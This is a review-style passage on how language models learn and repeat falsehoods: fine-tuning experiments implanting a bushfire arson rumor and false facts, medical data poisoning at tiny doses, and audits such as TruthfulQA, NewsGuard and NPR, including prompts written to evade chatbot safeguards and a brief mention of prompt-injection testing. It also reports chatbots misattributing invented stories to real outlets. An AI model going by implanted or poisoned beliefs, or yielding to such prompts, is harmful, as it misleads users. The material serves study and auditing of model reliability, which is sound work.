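Countries that differ in press freedom also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish a cause by itself. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that influence through training data best fits all six. They measured how favorable an answer was to a government, not whether it was false, and a favorable answer may contain no checkable errors.

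Their findings nevertheless suggest that a support ratio can rise without anyone trying to influence a language model. A government that controls the press adds documents that endorse its claims and censors those that would refute them. The Chinese articles were meant for Chinese readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that any effect on models has so far been unintentional. The ratio can also differ greatly between languages, so a claim that a model denies in English may need retesting in the language in which people tell it.

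## What a model keeps after training on a false story

Corpus counts can show that models more often repeat claims with a high support ratio, but not that the ratio causes the repetition. To test for a cause, a researcher has to change the text and keep everything else the same. One method is to continue training several copies of one trained model on the same background text for the same number of steps, changing only a few passages. One copy gets a false story, another a corrected version, and a third unrelated text.

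The comparison copies are necessary because extra training has side effects whether or not the statements are true. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on statements that the capital of Spain is Beijing, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.4 percentage points. A second copy, trained on statements that the capital is Madrid, lost 4.1 points. Without the second copy, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the false statements.

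Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, used extra training to vary something close to the support ratio. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. The share of false text therefore affects the answers, at least when the extra training contains only statements about these facts. The false answers probably stayed in the minority at 50% because the models already knew the facts.

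Each of those falsehoods was a single wrong answer, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah". A rumor has several parts, and a model could keep some and lose others.

### How 183 legal actions became 183 arson arrests

Tian and Rizoiu studied a rumor from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action, ranging from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people since early November. According to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021), police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit bushfires, and had acted against 53 for allegedly ignoring a total fire ban and 47 for dropping a lit cigarette or match. One man had allegedly lit a fire in scrubland to cook food.

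CNN (2020) reported these categories correctly. But on 7 January a News Corp headline in Australia read "Arson arrest toll soars", and Donald Trump Jr. then tweeted that police had arrested more than 180 alleged arsonists. Facebook users repeated the claim, often to argue that climate change was not to blame. A state inquiry later found that people had lit only 11 of 11,744 fires intending to cause a bushfire, according to *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022).

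The fire bans, cigarettes and cautions dropped out of the story, which Allport and Postman called leveling. The number stayed but became a count of arsonists. This is plausibly what they called assimilation, because arson is a familiar explanation for fires. People had made all these changes before any model was trained on the posts.

### Training a model on the posts

Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small model on the misleading Facebook posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral background text. The model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters according to their appendix, but Qwen3.5 according to the main text. They used 100 passages, which made up 4,500 of the 256,000 tokens (words and parts of words) in the extra training, or 1.76%. They ran each condition with three random seeds, which set arbitrary details of the training such as the choice of background text.

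They then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, interpretations, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. Two people who did not know how each model had been trained marked whether each answer asserted that police had arrested people for arson. The two agreed every time.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
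| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Before the extra training, the model had not asserted that anyone was arrested for arson. After training on the misleading posts, it did so 15 times, 13 of them in response to the prompts that did not mention arson. It made the claim most often when asked for a briefing, in seven of nine answers.

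Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. The other eight gave numbers such as 133, 18 or 13, as in "13 people were arrested for arson", so a tester who searched for "183" would miss them. Answers with different numbers are different claims of the same type under the definitions used for a catalogue.

The corrected posts had the opposite effect. Models trained on them usually described the legal action correctly but often got the number wrong, for example by writing that police had charged 14 people instead of 24.

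The results varied widely between seeds. The three models trained on the misleading posts made 5, 2 and 8 assertions in 12 answers each, while no model in the other conditions made more than one. If the kind of text made no difference, the model trained on the misleading posts would make the most assertions in all three seeds about once in 27 tries (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

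### Separating the number from the accusation

The Facebook posts changed both the number and the legal description, so the first experiment could not show which change taught the model the accusation. Tian and Rizoiu therefore wrote new passages that varied the two separately. The passages gave the number as 24 or 183 and described either charges over allegedly deliberate fires or arrests for arson. For each of these four combinations and a neutral condition, they trained three models with different seeds, then asked each of the 15 models four new questions.

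| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Neutral text | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The wording about arrests was enough to produce the accusation, even when the passages gave the correct number. Changing the number from 24 to 183 added only one more assertion of the accusation. The researchers also gave the same models the 12 earlier prompts. The accusation again appeared only after training on the wording about arrests, in 14 and 16 of 36 answers. The annotators could not settle one further answer.

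The wording about arrests also replaced the correct description, which was that police had charged people. Models trained on passages about arrests never said this, while models trained on passages about charges said it in at least half of their answers. But even among the 12 answers from models trained on the correct passages, only one gave the right number and the right charge and indicated that the charges were unproven.

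However, the experiment may exaggerate how much of the false story the models kept. The rumor was that arsonists had caused the fires and that police had caught more than 180 of them. The annotators counted "24 people were arrested for arson" and "13 people were arrested for arson" as assertions of this false claim. But the first is a much smaller error, since police had charged 24 people with lighting fires deliberately, and the second understates that number. A stricter test would check whether the models also blamed arsonists for most of the fires. These results clearly show that the models learned to describe the legal action as arson arrests, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models learned the larger story.

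### How the number changed during training

In the experiment with the Facebook posts, Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models 16 questions about how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. They asked at step 252 of training and again at the end, step 1,000. Across the three models trained on the misleading posts, the number of answers giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. Fifteen of those 22 early answers had changed to 133 by the end.

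To see how this would affect a decision, they applied two fixed rules to each reply, checking whether the number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. An agency might use such a rule to decide whether to send more investigators. The correct number, 24, is below both thresholds, while 183 and 133 are above both. Wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, even though the models had nearly stopped producing 183.

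Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models had lost the exact number but kept the gist that it was large. This is doubtful because the neutral models, which had not seen the misleading posts, often answered 133 too. Their wrong decisions also rose from 55 to 68 of 96, while the models trained on corrected posts ended with 48. The misleading posts therefore made decisions worse, but most of the errors also occurred without them. No model in any condition gave the correct number at the end.

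A simpler explanation is that the models garbled the digits. The numbers 133, 13 and 18 each differ from 183 by one changed or dropped digit, and the models trained on corrected posts similarly turned 24 into 14. All three groups were also trained on accurate passages in which 183 people faced legal action, so the neutral models may have garbled the same number. If so, the wrong decisions came from misremembered digits, not a lasting impression that there were many arsonists.

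### People changed the story and the model kept it

The models usually replaced the fading number instead of leaving it out, so a scorer would count an altered detail rather than leveling, which is the loss of a detail. Tian and Rizoiu did not measure whether the accusation took up more of the answers than of the posts, so there is no evidence of sharpening either. The clearest leveling happened when people reduced the police statement to a headline, and the models only preserved the result.

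When Llama 3.1 repeatedly retold a news report by translating it through Thai, it kept the figure of 50,000 but changed what the figure meant. This is the opposite of the bushfire answers, which kept the meaning but changed the figure. The translating model could copy the number from the previous version in its input, while the bushfire models had to answer from memory. This is a reason not to assume that a model will recall the same details it keeps when retelling a text, although the studies used different models and stories.

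Tian and Rizoiu compare their result to fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the general meaning of something longer than its exact details. The theory describes the answers well, but they tested only one set of related claims on one small model with three seeds. That is too little to establish that models generally retain accusations better than numbers. The rumor also made up a large share of the extra training, at 1.76%. By comparison, all the text matching Chinese state media made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues searched.

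A broader test would include stories in which the number is the memorable part, such as the tale that a chemist's misplaced decimal point made spinach seem to contain ten times as much iron as it does. If models trained on that tale kept the chemist and his mistake but not the factor of ten, the bushfire result would look more general.

### When a direct question gives the wrong impression

Testers usually check for a falsehood by asking about it directly. Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital to see whether a model's direct answer predicts how the falsehood affects a decision. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The game has eight cards, each with a city on it. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities, and a fixed rule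 picks the card that best fits the answers.

On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital on 2.7–21.3% of boards, compared with 0.3–6.9% for copies trained on true statements. Results from the direct questions therefore greatly overstated how often the falsehood would decide the game's outcome.

The direct test could also understate the harm. With half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice had moved from the true capital to the false one. Two copies trained on the truth differed in this way on only about three boards.

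Correction did not always repair the model's decisions. In one study, the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones and later retrained the model on the truth. After retraining, it preferred the right capital on 96.4–100% of direct comparisons but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A copy that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The corrected model rarely picked the false capital, and its answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost random, so it seems to have lost the ability to play rather than kept the false belief. When the researchers had added the false statements to the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected model scored 82.7%.

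To learn what a model does with a legend, a tester should therefore ask it whether the legend is true and also ask it for a summary or a recommendation.

### How much false text it takes

Daniel Alber and colleagues tested a much smaller dose in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, making medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon who led the team, told NYU Langone that models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified training data.

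In a corpus the size of Dolma, 0.001% would be about 23 million tokens, or 46,000 documents of 500 tokens each. An estimated 46,000 documents in Dolma also support a link between vaccines and autism. People can therefore produce this much false text about a popular subject without an organized attack. But a popular claim usually attracts refutations too, so the comparison does not predict how a model will answer.

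The review also describes a defense by Alber and colleagues, who checked the models' answers against a medical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This kind of check could also catch a false accusation whose number keeps changing, if somebody has recorded the correct relation.

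### How firmly a model holds a false fact

A model may repeat a falsehood when asked but abandon it when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then continued training Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The false facts typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

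One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model direct questions and gave it tasks that depended on the temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. They had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. The trained models mostly kept plausible falsehoods through all of these tests and often defended them. When the researchers put a false fact in the prompt instead of training on it, the model used it in tasks but often dropped it when challenged.

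Falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The probability the original model gave a false fact predicted much of the outcome, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). It made little difference whether the documents cited respected institutions, invented ones or none. But the documents all agreed with one another, so the experiment does not show how a model chooses between reliable and unreliable sources that contradict each other.

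The bushfire models were easier to correct than Slocum and colleagues' model. When Tian and Rizoiu explained the different kinds of legal action in the prompt, none of the 12 answers from models trained on misleading posts made the arson-arrest claim, although three still gave a wrong number of people charged. The amount of false training text may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for each fact, over 4,000 times as much as the 4,500 tokens in the bushfire experiment. Their model was also much larger, and it was challenged by a second model arguing against the false belief, not given a reference text.

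Training on documents doesn't always produce such firm beliefs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model on a few hundred documents per fact and stated the fact in the prompt. The model accepted these facts more readily than a model without this training did, but it still gave them up when someone pushed back over several turns.

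## What audits based on lists of known falsehoods have found

Unlike the researchers in the training experiments, auditors of commercial chatbots usually don't know which false text a model learned from. They start with a list of false claims already circulating, write questions about each claim, grade the answers and report how often the chatbot repeated a falsehood. Their choices at each step can greatly change the reported rate.

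### Choosing claims, writing questions and grading answers

*TruthfulQA* illustrates all three steps because Lin and colleagues described their method in detail. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), GPT-3's answers averaged 0.21 overall and 0.28 on the unfiltered questions, which implies an average of about 0.14 on the filtered ones. Filtering is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions.

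The text around a question can matter even more. With a standard prompt containing a few trivia questions and answers, GPT-3 was truthful 20% of the time. It was truthful 58% of the time when the prompt described a professor who avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and 12.5% of the time when the prompt contained a conspiracy theorist's answers.

Most of the rise from 20% to 58% depended on a grading rule. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it stated no falsehood, so a model that always answered "I have no comment" would have scored 100%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

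Auditors also have to decide whether the chatbot chooses from a list of answers or writes its own. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about events that the BBC had reported within the previous day. Given five options, the best chatbots chose the right one more than 90% of the time. In a smaller comparison, accuracy was 16–17% lower on average when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

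The error rate an auditor reports depends on whether they count answers or the claims within them. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of news questions, 8.9% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one false claim, but on average 0.85% of the claims in an answer were false. Long answers have more chances to include an error because they contain more claims. If 1% of a chatbot's claims were false and the errors were independent, about 10% of its ten-claim answers would contain an error, compared with 39% of its fifty-claim answers.

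### TruthfulQA, its categories and its flaws

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories. In 2021 the best model answered 58% of them truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% of a 250-question sample truthfully. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percentage points less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size.

This pattern has since disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which Lin and colleagues posted in January 2025, reports that the highest scores now often belong to the most capable models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance. Post-training explains part of the improvement, and developers may have targeted TruthfulQA or similar questions. The top three models on the public leaderboard llm-stats are small ones from Microsoft and IBM,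 and the highest score is 77.5%. The absence of larger models from these places suggests that developers of the strongest models no longer report their scores.

Lin and colleagues chose the categories themselves, and some of them match folklore genres. Superstitions correspond to the folk beliefs in the North Carolina collection that Wayland Hand edited, conspiracies are close to rumors and legends, and proverbs are a folklore genre too. But health, law and economics are subjects, so a question in any of these categories could concern a legend, a belief or a plain error. "Misconceptions", which has 100 questions, could include almost any question in the test. The question about cracking your knuckles is under health, although its source is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions.

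The category "Indexical Error: Identity" is named for a type of error rather than a genre or subject. One of its questions is "Are you an artificial intelligence?", and the open model GPT-J answered no. That answer is true when people give it about themselves, so the model was not repeating a false story. A catalogue of recurring falsehoods should leave out such questions.

In the fiction category, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the function of a monkey's paw, and GPT-3's answer described it as a talisman that grants wishes. This accurately summarizes a well-known horror story, but they counted it as false because their questions concern the real world. In Bascom's terms, GPT-3 presented a story told as fiction as if it were fact. Legends are already told as fact, so a model can present them that way just by copying the people who tell them.

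The categories are also too small for precise comparisons. Apart from misconceptions, they average about 19 questions each. If a model answers half of 20 questions truthfully, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points in either direction. In addition, a category could look difficult for GPT-3 mainly because Lin and colleagues had filtered out its easier questions.

The multiple-choice version had a more serious flaw. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could guess the answer by picking the odd one out. Lin and colleagues replaced it with a version that has one true and one false option per question. Nearly all models did better on the new version, so Lin and colleagues doubted that models had been exploiting the flaw.

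The new version also has a flaw. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only features of the answers, such as length, hedges and negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the project's page, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly unavoidable, since "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. Namjoo and colleagues kept 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier does little better than chance. The models they tested ranked in nearly the same order on this shorter version, so the flaw affects the meaning of the scores more than the ranking of the models.

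### NewsGuard's changing audits

NewsGuard's audits use recent claims. It keeps a database, False Claim Fingerprints, which Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* describes as a catalogue of provably false claims spreading online. The claims concern politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands. For the August 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 10 claims and wrote three prompts about each, according to Euronews (2025). The neutral prompt is a question about the claim, the leading prompt assumes that the claim is true, and the malicious prompt is written to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

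Each chatbot answered only 30 prompts, so one answer could change its rate by more than three percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, published the results for each chatbot. Claude repeated false claims in 3 answers (10%), ChatGPT in 12 (40%) and Inflection's chatbot in 17 (56.67%).

The main finding of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) was that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The table includes two audits from the summer of 2025, one by Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, and one from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

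| Audit | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked it | Repeated it or gave no response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

From one August to the next, the share of prompts on which chatbots repeated the false claim nearly doubled, but the share on which they debunked it also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, repetition rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, a much smaller increase. The last column, which NewsGuard called the "fail rate" in its monthly reports, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got worse therefore depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a false answer. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but that is usually less bad than a false one.

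NewsGuard has not always treated refusals as failures. In an earlier audit of 19 Russian narratives, described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it graded both refusals and debunks "No Misinformation". For its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard tested only claims from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated them or failed to respond 24% of the time. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, reported that this combined rate was above 50% in Russian and in Chinese, higher than in English.

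With so few claims, each one has a large influence on the overall rate. In June 2025, social media users said that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran during its war with Israel. No such flight had entered Iranian airspace, but the *Telegraph* and an Australian news site reported the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it in answer to a direct question. If the audit had used an older claim instead, the rate might have been noticeably lower.

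The margin of error is also larger than the 5 percentage points or so that would apply to 300 independent answers at a rate of 35%. The audit collected 30 answers about each of ten claims, and chatbots that search the same web are likely to make the same mistakes. If all 30 answers about a claim were always the same, the audit would amount to ten results, with a margin of about 30 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, so the rise from 18% to 35% could partly reflect the choice of claims.

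NewsGuard now publishes the audit quarterly. In the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for January, 11 chatbots repeated 10 false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on 10 claims again in May, but its public announcement doesn't give the rate. NewsGuard sells to AI companies, which doesn't make its results wrong but is a good reason to want the prompts and answers published in full.

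### State propaganda in July 2026

NewsGuard also supplied the claims for a test with NPR in which chatbots did better. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that had appeared since December 2025 and that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?". In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

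NPR's reviewers checked three things in each answer:

- whether it began with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the premise if the question was a leading one
- whether it accurately analyzed the premise or its sources at any point
- whether it reached the right conclusion

Reviewers classified an answer as a debunk if it passed all three checks and as a complete failure if it failed all three. They called anything in between "muddled" and counted it as a failure too. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. In one case, Russian outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

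Meta AI's answer to another question shows why NPR needed a middle category. The question was about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The sixth paragraph of the answer added that Meta AI could not find official confirmation, a warning that a reader who stopped early would have missed.

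NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one reliable link was enough to pass, even if the user would have had to pick it out from several bad ones. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary results, although Google's debunked the falsehoods most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

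Google objected to the method, although it said its products had performed well. A spokesperson said that many "so-called 'failed' responses" gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The second objection is fair, because a failure rate on questions about propaganda doesn't measure the share of ordinary users who receive propaganda. The first is weaker, because links don't correct an answer that presents a false event as real. Still, some muddled answers probably did help readers.

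Google and Microsoft have since changed the results for some of the questions. Microsoft's search engine, for example, no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR sent it. Repeating the test with the same questions could therefore give better results even if the products handled new propaganda no better.

The difference between NewsGuard's 28% failure rate in January and NPR's rate of about 25% in July also does not show that chatbots improved, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures, tested fewer chatbots and used no malicious prompts. For example, a chatbot that repeated false claims in answer to 15% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 65% of malicious ones would average 35% across the three types, but only 20% without the malicious prompts.

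### Old and much-debunked myths

Most of the claims in these audits were less than a year old, and models do better with some old myths. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 statements from a popular book of psychological myths was true or false. One statement was that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In an earlier study, two groups of people had accepted 51% and 63%.

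The test counted all 50 statements as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored perfectly. Some are also debatable, including the statement that psychiatric labels stigmatize and harm people. A better test would mix in true statements that sound like myths, and so would a better news audit. For example, a woman in Canton, Ohio, killed and ate a cat, but an audit made up entirely of false claims would not detect a chatbot that denied it.

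Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a passage supporting each myth and added it to the prompt. Llama 3.3 then accepted 65% of the myths and Gemini 51%, although Llama 4 accepted only 4%. With passages that refuted the myths, every model except GPT-4o rejected all of them. The models could therefore produce both sides of the argument, so their errors were not simply gaps in what they had learned. The passage in the prompt influenced which side they took.

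Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have seen more text refuting the myths than supporting them. This would fit the contrast between the claims about vaccines and fluoride, but the researchers had no access to the training data. New propaganda has attracted fewer refutations for a chatbot to find. However, the myth study and the news audits used different models, prompts and grading, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the age of the claims alone. To test the effect of age, an auditor would have to give the same chatbots old and new falsehoods in prompts worded the same way.

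### What neutral and leading questions measure

Answering a leading question well takes more steps than answering a neutral one, because the chatbot must notice the false presupposition and contradict the user as well as judge the claim.

A chatbot can fail this test without having learned any false story. For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 German prompts that falsely placed a politician at another party's conference. One was a question about whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke to the Christian Democrats. The researchers invented these events rather than taking them from rumors, so the models' training data is unlikely to include them.

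| Model | Rejected the presupposition | Gave an unclear answer | Accepted the presupposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 2% | 6% | 92% |

GPT-4o accepted 18% of presuppositions about ordinary conference activities, such as speeches, but only 2% about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. It also rejected fewer presuppositions about the Social Democrats and the Left, which are politically close, than about pairs of parties that included the far-right AfD. Models seem to rely partly on whether an event is plausible. Plausibility is a poor test for legends because they usually sound plausible to the people who tell them.

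These models are old, and two of them are small, but newer products have the same weakness. Suzgun and colleagues altered facts in questions about real news stories. Chatbots that had answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19–70% of the altered ones correctly, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. The chatbot that noticed the most false premises (80%) was second in accuracy. The most accurate chatbot noticed only 59% but was better at finding the right information, so noticing a false premise and finding the correct answer are partly separate abilities.

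An auditor can learn more from a pair of questions about one claim than from either question alone.

| Neutral question | Leading question | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denies the claim | Challenges the premise | The chatbot has the right information and uses it |
| Denies the claim | Accepts the premise | It can identify the falsehood but goes along with the user |
| Accepts the claim | Accepts the premise | It has learned or retrieved the false story |
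| Accepts the claim | Challenges the premise | Random variation, or different search results |

Averaging the two kinds of question hides these differences. Suppose one chatbot fails on none of the neutral questions and half of the leading ones, while another fails on a quarter of each, so both have an average failure rate of 25%. Training the first to challenge false premises would probably help. The second also needs better information, because its failures on neutral questions are good evidence that it repeats the stories even without a false premise to accept.

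### Whether failures cluster by kind of story

A list-based audit can show that a chatbot repeats a particular falsehood, and it allows a fair comparison between chatbots that answer the same questions at the same time. It usually can't show whether a model is especially prone to one kind of story.

Suppose an auditor tests three variants of each of four legend types, and a model repeats six of the 12. The failures might be all the variants of two types, or they might be spread over all four. The failure rate is 50% either way, but knowing a new story's type would help predict whether the model will repeat it only in the first case. If the six failures were random, the chance that they would be all the variants of two types is 1 in 154 (6 of the 924 ways to choose six claims from 12).

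The existing lists don't allow this calculation because they rarely include several variants of one story. NewsGuard's database is organized by subject, and each audit uses only a few claims. The rumor about the plane to Iran would go under international affairs and the rumor about the van in Detroit under politics, though in both, people saw what looked like a delivery and inferred a secret cargo. If a chatbot repeated both, an auditor working by subject would record two unrelated failures. TruthfulQA is much longer, but its questions within a category mostly concern different beliefs, so a low score for conspiracies could reflect a few hard questions rather than a general tendency to repeat conspiracy stories.

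Auditors could test for clustering by including several documented variants of each story, told about different people and places. They would also have to word and grade the questions the same way for every variant. Otherwise, a cluster of failures might only mean that one type of story had more leading questions than the others.

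## Whether a taxonomy of falsehoods improves red-teaming coverage

A red team with a list of legend types can check that it has written prompts for every type, but this doesn't guarantee that it will find more of a model's failures. No published study appears to have compared red teaming with and without a folklore taxonomy. The closest work, including *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, develops programs that recognize motifs in texts but doesn't use the motifs to test models for falsehoods. However, researchers have studied whether other kinds of lists help testers, and ecologists have developed ways to estimate how much a search has missed.

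### Covering a list and covering the failures

Coverage can mean either list coverage, the share of headings on a list that testers have tried, or failure coverage, the share of a model's failure types that testers have found.

Suppose a team writes five prompts for each of the 40 legend types in a catalogue, so its list coverage is 100%. If the model repeats legends of 50 types, 20 of which are missing from the catalogue, and the team finds 25 of the 50, its failure coverage is only 50%. Testing every type in a taxonomy therefore guarantees full list coverage but not full failure coverage.

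In this example, the team also missed five types that were in the catalogue. It may have chosen variants that the model handles well, or the model may repeat the legend only some of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no observed failures can still have a real chance of causing one. If a model repeats a legend in 10% of its answers to a prompt, five attempts have a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of all producing correct answers.

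*AutoPI* (2026), which studies prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI agent will read), uses a measure between these two. It counts a listed technique as covered only if at least one test using it succeeded. Working through the whole list covered more than 90% of the techniques but took more attempts than the other methods, none of which exceeded 65%. *AutoPI* used the same list to guide and score the tests, so the result doesn't show how many techniques the list left out. A low score could mean either that the tests were poor or that the model was robust.

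### Estimating how many types remain

Testers can estimate how many failures they haven't found, just as ecologists trapping insects in a forest can estimate how many species they haven't caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to software testing by treating each test input as a captured animal and each kind of program behavior as a species.

A common estimator is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao:

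S = observed + f1² / (2 × f2)

Here S is the estimated total number of kinds, "observed" is the number found so far, f1 is the number seen exactly once and f2 is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a red team finds 60 failures that belong to 25 legend types, with 10 types seen once and 5 seen twice. The estimate is 25 + 100/10, or 35 types, so about ten remain undiscovered.

*Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that the formula uses only the rare types because common ones contain almost no information about what is missing. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) show where the formula comes from in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. If every type turns up λ times on average during the testing, the number of types seen once should be about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be about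 λ/2 times the number seen once. In the example, 10 types were seen once and 5 were seen twice, so λ is 1 and the number never seen should also be about 10.

Real legends don't all turn up equally often. When some are much rarer than others, the formula tends to underestimate the total, so the result is better read as "at least 35". *Saved in translation*, which uses Chao1 to study medieval French and Dutch literature, accepts this limitation on the grounds that a reliable minimum is more useful than an inaccurate best guess.

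The same counts also give the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. Turing's method, which Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays, divides the number of types seen once by the number of failures, which gives 10/60, or about 17%. So although the team has found roughly 71% of the types (25/35), those types account for about 83% of the failures. The 83% is more useful for predicting how often users will meet a new type of falsehood. The 71% matters more if one of the rare types could do serious harm, such as a legend that recommends a poisonous remedy.

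### How filing and prompt choice distort the estimate

Small classification errors can change the estimate greatly. If coders mistakenly split two of the types seen twice into four types seen once, the estimate rises from 35 to about 60. Biologists face a similar problem when errors in reading DNA add nonexistent species to their counts. Since coders often disagree about narratives, a team should have two people classify the failures independently and report both estimates.

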